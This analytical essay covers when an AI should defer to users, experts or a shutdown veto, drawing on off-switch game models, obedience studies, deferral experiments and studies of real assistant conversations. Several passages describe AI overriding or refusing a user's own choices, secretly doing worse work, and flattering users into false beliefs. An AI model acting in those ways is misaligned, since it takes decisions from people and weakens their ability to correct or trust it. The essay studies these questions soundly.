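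A model can know many facts without recognizing which ones it lacks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. But its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the questions it failed to get right, which implies that it answered only about 59 percent of all questions correctly but about 5 percent wrongly.

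A low hallucination rate can mislead in the same way as a low rate of giving way when users disagree. A model could achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing every slightly difficult question, including many it would have got right.

Models also differ in whether they hold back from committing to an answer when it depends on chance. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), some models always held back on such tasks and others never did. More capable models were not consistently better at holding back.

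When deciding whether to defer, a language model may take account of its own uncertainty but not of the expert's reliability. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models that could either answer a question or consult an expert for a score deduction. All seven asked for help more often when they were less confident, as they should. But the deferral rule described earlier also depends on the expert's reliability. Under that rule, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

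At the highest fee, consulting the expert could only lower a model's score, because even a correct expert answer earned fewer points than a wrong answer given alone. The seven models still consulted the expert on 21 to 94 percent of questions. In a wider test of 46 models, including some GPT-6 versions, 16 did so more than half the time at that fee. The seven models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger, so their difficulty was in working out what the accuracy and the fee implied for the decision.

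In a separate experiment with eight models, You and colleagues used a fixed rule, instead of the model, to choose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule chose whichever answer had the higher expected score, and it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did no better when it used a model's stated confidence in each answer than when it used only the model's average accuracy. Stated confidence therefore did not help identify which questions to hand over to the expert, and an assistant would need that information to know when to rely on its user.

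## When an AI should yield to a person's contrary wish

An AI yields when it acts on a person's wish instead of its own judgment of what is best for that person. It has to choose between the two only when they disagree. Average accuracy also includes the cases where they agree, so it isn't enough to decide whether the AI should yield.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 percent of yes-or-no questions about its users' lives, the users are right about 70 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 56 and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, where the AI is right 24 times and the user 14 times. Suppose also that in 10 of these 38 cases the user gives a specific reason, such as an employer about to close, and is right in 8 of them.

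| When the AI yields | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80 |
| Always | 70 |
| Only when the user gives a specific reason | 86 |
| Only when the user is right | 94 |

Nobody could follow the last policy, but it sets the limit on what an AI could gain by sorting disagreements well. Users who give no reason are right in only 6 of 28 cases (21 percent).

With the same two averages, the AI and the users could disagree in anywhere from 10 to 50 cases. If the users were wrong about everything the AI got wrong, there would be 10 disagreements, and the AI would be right in all of them. If the users were right about everything the AI got wrong, there would be 50, and the users would be right in 20. Either way, the AI is right in 10 more disagreements than the users are, because that is the gap between 80 and 70. So the AI should keep to its own judgment if it has to treat all disagreements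 alike and every mistake is equally serious, but often neither condition holds.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when an AI has reason to let a person switch it off. The same reasoning applies to any veto. In the model, the AI's goal is the person's good, and it is considering an act without knowing how good or bad that act would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow or veto it.

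Suppose an AI is considering an act worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows what the act is worth and vetoes it only when it is bad, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a veto by a perfectly informed and rational person never makes things worse on average, because such a person blocks only acts that are worse than doing nothing.

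Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that works for any error rate. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Giving a person a veto can help even when the person is a worse judge than the AI. In this example, it raises the average value as long as the person's error rate is below one third. An AI that assumes the act is good is right 80 percent of the time, and the average value is 4. Giving a veto to someone who is right only 70 percent of the time raises the average to 4.4, because a bad act does twice as much harm as a good act does good, and the person stops 70 percent of the bad ones.

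The case for a veto gets weaker as the AI becomes more certain. If the act is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the person's error rate, so the veto helps only if the person errs less than about 10 percent of the time. Calibration therefore matters. Suppose the AI believes the probability is 0.95 when it is really 0.8, and the person errs 20 percent of the time. The AI will act alone and get 4 on average, although waiting would average 5.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that people will find an overconfident AI hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be of little use.

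Their example of someone who shouldn't have a veto is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They assume that adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That seems doubtful for career changes, which people rarely make and often make under stress. The game also covers only cases where a person stops the AI from acting, but many contrary wishes are requests for the AI to do something it advises against.

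### When the AI's model leaves something out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders instead of vetoes. In its model, a person gives an AI a series of orders, and the AI can follow each one or do something else. The AI doesn't know how much the person cares about each feature of an action, but it can estimate this from the orders and choose the action that best fits the estimate.

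If a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, an AI that makes the best use of all the orders so far does better on average than one that follows each order literally. It must sometimes disobey, because an AI that always obeys can't do better than its orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the AI eventually gains by using its own estimate, although it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

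This result depends on the AI having the right list of features. In simulations where the person cared about features missing from the AI's list, the AI disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than an AI that always obeyed. Extra features that the person didn't care about were much less harmful. They made the AI more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

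Suppose an AI career assistant models people as wanting only higher pay, shorter hours and more security from a job. A user asks for help leaving an office job for a nursing job that is worse on all three. The assistant can explain this request only as a mistake, because its model doesn't include wanting to care for sick people. Milli and colleagues prove that an AI of the kind they study will never follow an order that none of the preferences in its model can explain. A missing preference therefore causes the same problem as a missing fact, such as the broken leg.

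They also propose a way to detect the problem. The AI obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any preferences would make that order the best choice. If it often can't find any, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing, and when none were missing, results were no worse after the first ten orders. The simulated people had randomly generated preferences and made a simple kind of error, so the method might work less well with real people. Still, it suggests that an assistant that repeatedly can't explain a user's choices should suspect it is missing something that matters to the user. Milli and colleagues conclude that until the models are better, AI systems should err on the side of obedience.

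### When each side has facts the other lacks

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the person and the AI each know only half of this. A user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer has the old or new operating system version, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

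| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on the new system, and the average value is 1. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by asking only about the new code and running the old code without asking, since the old code never does much damage. If either side tells the other what it knows, they can run the code exactly when it matches the system, which raises the average to 2.

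Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving one of them partial information can have odd effects. In some versions of their model, making the person better informed causes the AI to ask less often. These results assume that the person is perfectly rational and that asking carries no penalty.

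A question from the AI also has to mean something to the person who receives it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is partly broken, so the grab would be worth −840 to the operator, compared with +430 on a sound shelf. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard. The operator would therefore approve the grab, because its expected value given that belief is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

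The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator treats the question as routine and approves anyway, asking achieves nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack will probably fall. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the robot asks and the operator stops it. An assistant that asks "are you sure?" before every task would probably teach its users to ignore the question when it matters.

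### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time, and *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models how many an AI should ask before it guesses the rest of what a user wants. In a simple case, 90 percent of travelers want the expensive option for every part of a trip, and 10 percent want the cheap one. Each part that matches the traveler's wish adds one point, and each question the traveler answers subtracts one.

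For a trip with three parts, an AI that always books the expensive option without asking earns 2.7 points on average. Asking one question would reveal what the traveler wants but lower the score to 2 points, so the AI shouldn't ask, and budget travelers get nothing they wanted. For a trip with 30 parts, booking without asking earns 27 points and asking one question earns 29, so the AI should ask.

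Park and colleagues also used the sushi rankings of 5,000 people to test how many of ten kinds of sushi an AI should ask about. Four questions gave the best average result when the researchers subtracted 0.3 points per question. When they put much more weight on the worst-served people, the best number rose to nine and then to ten. A company that maximizes average satisfaction will therefore tend to ask people with unusual tastes too few questions, and these people are the most likely to have a good reason for rejecting standard advice. A career change affects years of someone's life, so one question about it is a small burden, even if most users would have given the expected answer.

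### A wish as evidence and a wish as a decision

In all these models, an AI yields because yielding leads to better results. A wish counts as evidence about what is good for the person, and an AI that knew enough could ignore it. On another view, an AI should yield to some wishes however much it knows, because the decision belongs to the person.

Suppose Nadia wants to leave her office job and train as a nurse, and her brother, who has a long record of predicting correctly what will make her happy, thinks she will hate nursing. If her wish were only evidence of what will make her happy, his objection should count for more. But most people would say that he may warn her and that she decides. Her right to decide doesn't depend on being the best judge of her own happiness, so an AI wouldn't gain that right by judging better than she does.

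*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) distinguishes how far someone should rely on an AI assistant from how much authority the assistant has. Reliance should depend on how good the assistant is, while its authority depends on what the person has granted it. Nadia could reasonably believe nearly everything an assistant tells her about nursing salaries and still not let it choose her career.

People can also deliberately give an AI authority. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, not just avoid harming them. They accept that someone might choose an assistant that pushes back against passing impulses in favor of long-term goals, which they call "consented guidance", and they contrast this with a system whose designers set the goals for its users. If Nadia once asked her assistant to stop her from quitting jobs in anger, holding back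 a resignation letter for a day would carry out her own wish. The same delay would be hard to justify if the company had decided that people should keep steady jobs.

A person's authority over their own life doesn't cover what they want to do to other people, and it requires some ability to understand the decision, which the toddler in the car lacks. Patients who can't speak can no longer decide, so relatives and doctors have to treat their past wishes mostly as evidence. Many wishes also mix a decision with a belief. "I want to be a nurse" is Nadia's to decide, but "I can live on my savings for three years" is a claim that an assistant can check.

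### Follow, yield or ask

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to send a resignation letter today and gives no reason. The assistant estimates a 30 percent chance that she will be glad she left. It also knows that her employer pays tuition for staff who stay until June.

One policy is to follow the better judge. The best argument for it is the number of people it would help. In the opening example, the AI is right in 22 of the 28 disagreements where the user gives no reason, so yielding in all of them would add 16 wrong decisions per 100 cases. The policy lets a good reason change the AI's judgment, but Nadia gave none, so the assistant would refuse to send the letter. She could then send it herself in a minute. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) notes that overly restrictive responses lead people to stop using a system or find ways around it. A refusal would be harder to get around if the assistant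 controlled her bank account or her job applications, but a mistaken refusal would then also do more damage.

Another policy is to yield unless the harm is grave. People then know what to expect. They also don't have to justify their choices to the AI, which protects them when it is confidently wrong. Under this policy, the assistant sends Nadia's letter at once, but it would refuse to transfer all her savings to a stranger who had just phoned her.

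The value of evidence alone does not easily justify limiting an AI's veto to grave harm. The arithmetic of the off-switch game can favor overriding a person as well as deferring to them. If a user's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, an AI that errs less than a third of the time would improve the average result by vetoing plans it thought were bad. The same reasoning would justify vetoing ordinary choices. People who want to restrict the veto to grave harm must also argue that ordinary choices belong to the person, and they must define "grave" narrowly. If it covered a career that someone might regret, the AI could overrule almost anything, using the same forecasts that people wanted protection from.

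If the assistant yields to Nadia at once, she may go ahead without knowing about the tuition. The assistant can avoid this by asking once about her reasons, telling her about the tuition and its forecast, and then sending the letter if she still wants it sent, even if she'd rather not explain. Asking a second and third time would pressure her.

Suppose the AI explains its concern in all 38 disagreements and then does whatever the user decides. How well this works depends on which users it persuades.

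| Mistaken users who change their minds (of 24) | Correct users who change their minds (of 14) | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 12 | 2 | 80 |
| 18 | 2 | 86 |

In the third row, the users make every decision and the result is as good as if the AI had never yielded. The assistant in the second row is merely persuasive, and it does less good because it talks the same share of both groups out of their plans. To get close to the last row's result, an assistant would have to give people facts they can check against what they already know, without flattery or pressure.

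For decisions about a user's own life, I think the best of these policies is to ask and inform the user before yielding. The AI can learn private information that the user is able to express, and it doesn't need to know in advance which unexplained wishes are wise. The policy still needs an exception for grave harm, and some people will make mistakes that a more forceful assistant would have prevented.

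### From better judgment to general authority

Judging better than people on average doesn't by itself give an AI authority over their choices. An accountant may understand a client's taxes far better than the client does, but isn't entitled to take over the client's bank account. The client can hand over part of the work and later take it back.

A good average can also hide large differences between topics. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time on half of the questions it receives, such as those about drug interactions, and 65 percent on the other half, such as those about relationships. Its average is 80 percent. Users who are right 70 percent of the time in both areas have a worse average but are better judges of relationships. Giving the AI authority over both areas because of its higher average would leave half of the decisions to the less accurate judge.

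When everybody uses the same model, people in similar situations also get the same errors. Suppose a million people consult a model that gives bad career advice to anyone caring for a disabled relative, and 2 percent of them are caring for one. The model gives those 20,000 people the same bad advice. A million human advisers might make as many mistakes, but they would make different ones, so a second opinion would help. If two independent advisers each miss a problem 20 percent of the time, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. Asking the same model twice offers much less protection. Park and colleagues also point out that when an AI fills in what users leave unsaid, its guesses tend to favor majority tastes and make results more alike.

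Objections are one of the few ways to discover such a blind spot. If thousands of carers reject the same advice, the company has a reason to investigate. But if the AI overrules them, nobody finds out how their own plans would have turned out, just as nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved. People may also stop objecting once they see it makes no difference. The test that Milli and colleagues propose works only because the AI obeys orders for a while before judging them.

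If an AI learned in this way by yielding to 100 users' unexplained wishes, and 21 of those users were right, the other 79 would end up worse off than if they had followed its advice. A company shouldn't yield to people merely to collect data on their mistakes. But if the decision belongs to the user anyway, the company can learn from the results without taking any choice away.

### Published rules and real conversations

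OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules for its models as a framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts and respecting users' freedom. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions." It also said they should avoid steering people toward an agenda, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback, while taking precautions against serious harm. This guidance comes close to having the model ask, inform and then yield to the user.

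Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses its principles during training to critique and revise its own answers. Anthropic relies mostly on judgment instead of fixed rules, because rules can work badly in unexpected situations, but it keeps some absolute prohibitions for high-stakes cases. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't helping, and it should never secretly do worse work. If Claude thought Nadia's resignation was a mistake, it could say so or openly decline to write the letter, but it could not write a weak letter and present it as its best.

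This openness matters under every policy because a user who knows that the assistant has refused can go elsewhere. If the assistant deliberately writes a bad letter instead, it takes the decision away from the user without telling them.

Models have not always behaved as such rules suggest. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with simulated users in *HumanAgencyBench* and found low to moderate support for people's control over their own choices. In one set of tests, the user held an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and had to choose between that value and an ordinary benefit like money. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting these unusual values. In another set, users asked the model to make a major decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would do whatever it chose. The benchmark gives higher scores to models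 that hand the decision back. That is debatable, since some users may sincerely want to delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably prefer assistants that score lower.

Delegation can go wrong in actual use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

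The study found harm from too much agreement and from too much direction. Models most often put users at risk of false beliefs by confirming what they already believed, including elaborate theories about being followed. Most users who clearly adopted such beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. Other users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it at once, and some said they should have listened to their own intuition. Signs of such actions appeared in only about 1 in 5,600 conversations, but users who regret something may never return to say so.

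Users' ratings would not reliably correct these problems. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Ratings fell below average when a conversation showed that the user had already acted against their own values, but by then it was too late to prevent the action. The study covers one company's assistant and single conversations, so it can't show how often users went on to benefit from advice they had simply accepted.

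In the risky conversations, users rarely pushed back. They asked what to do, accepted the answer and came back for the next step. A policy of yielding to contrary wishes doesn't help people who never form one, or who notice it only after sending the message. *When History Overrides Intent* similarly argues that having the final choice doesn't by itself give someone control. It cites research in which prompting people to examine an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it. Before writing a message to a user's partner, an assistant could likewise ask what the user wants to say.
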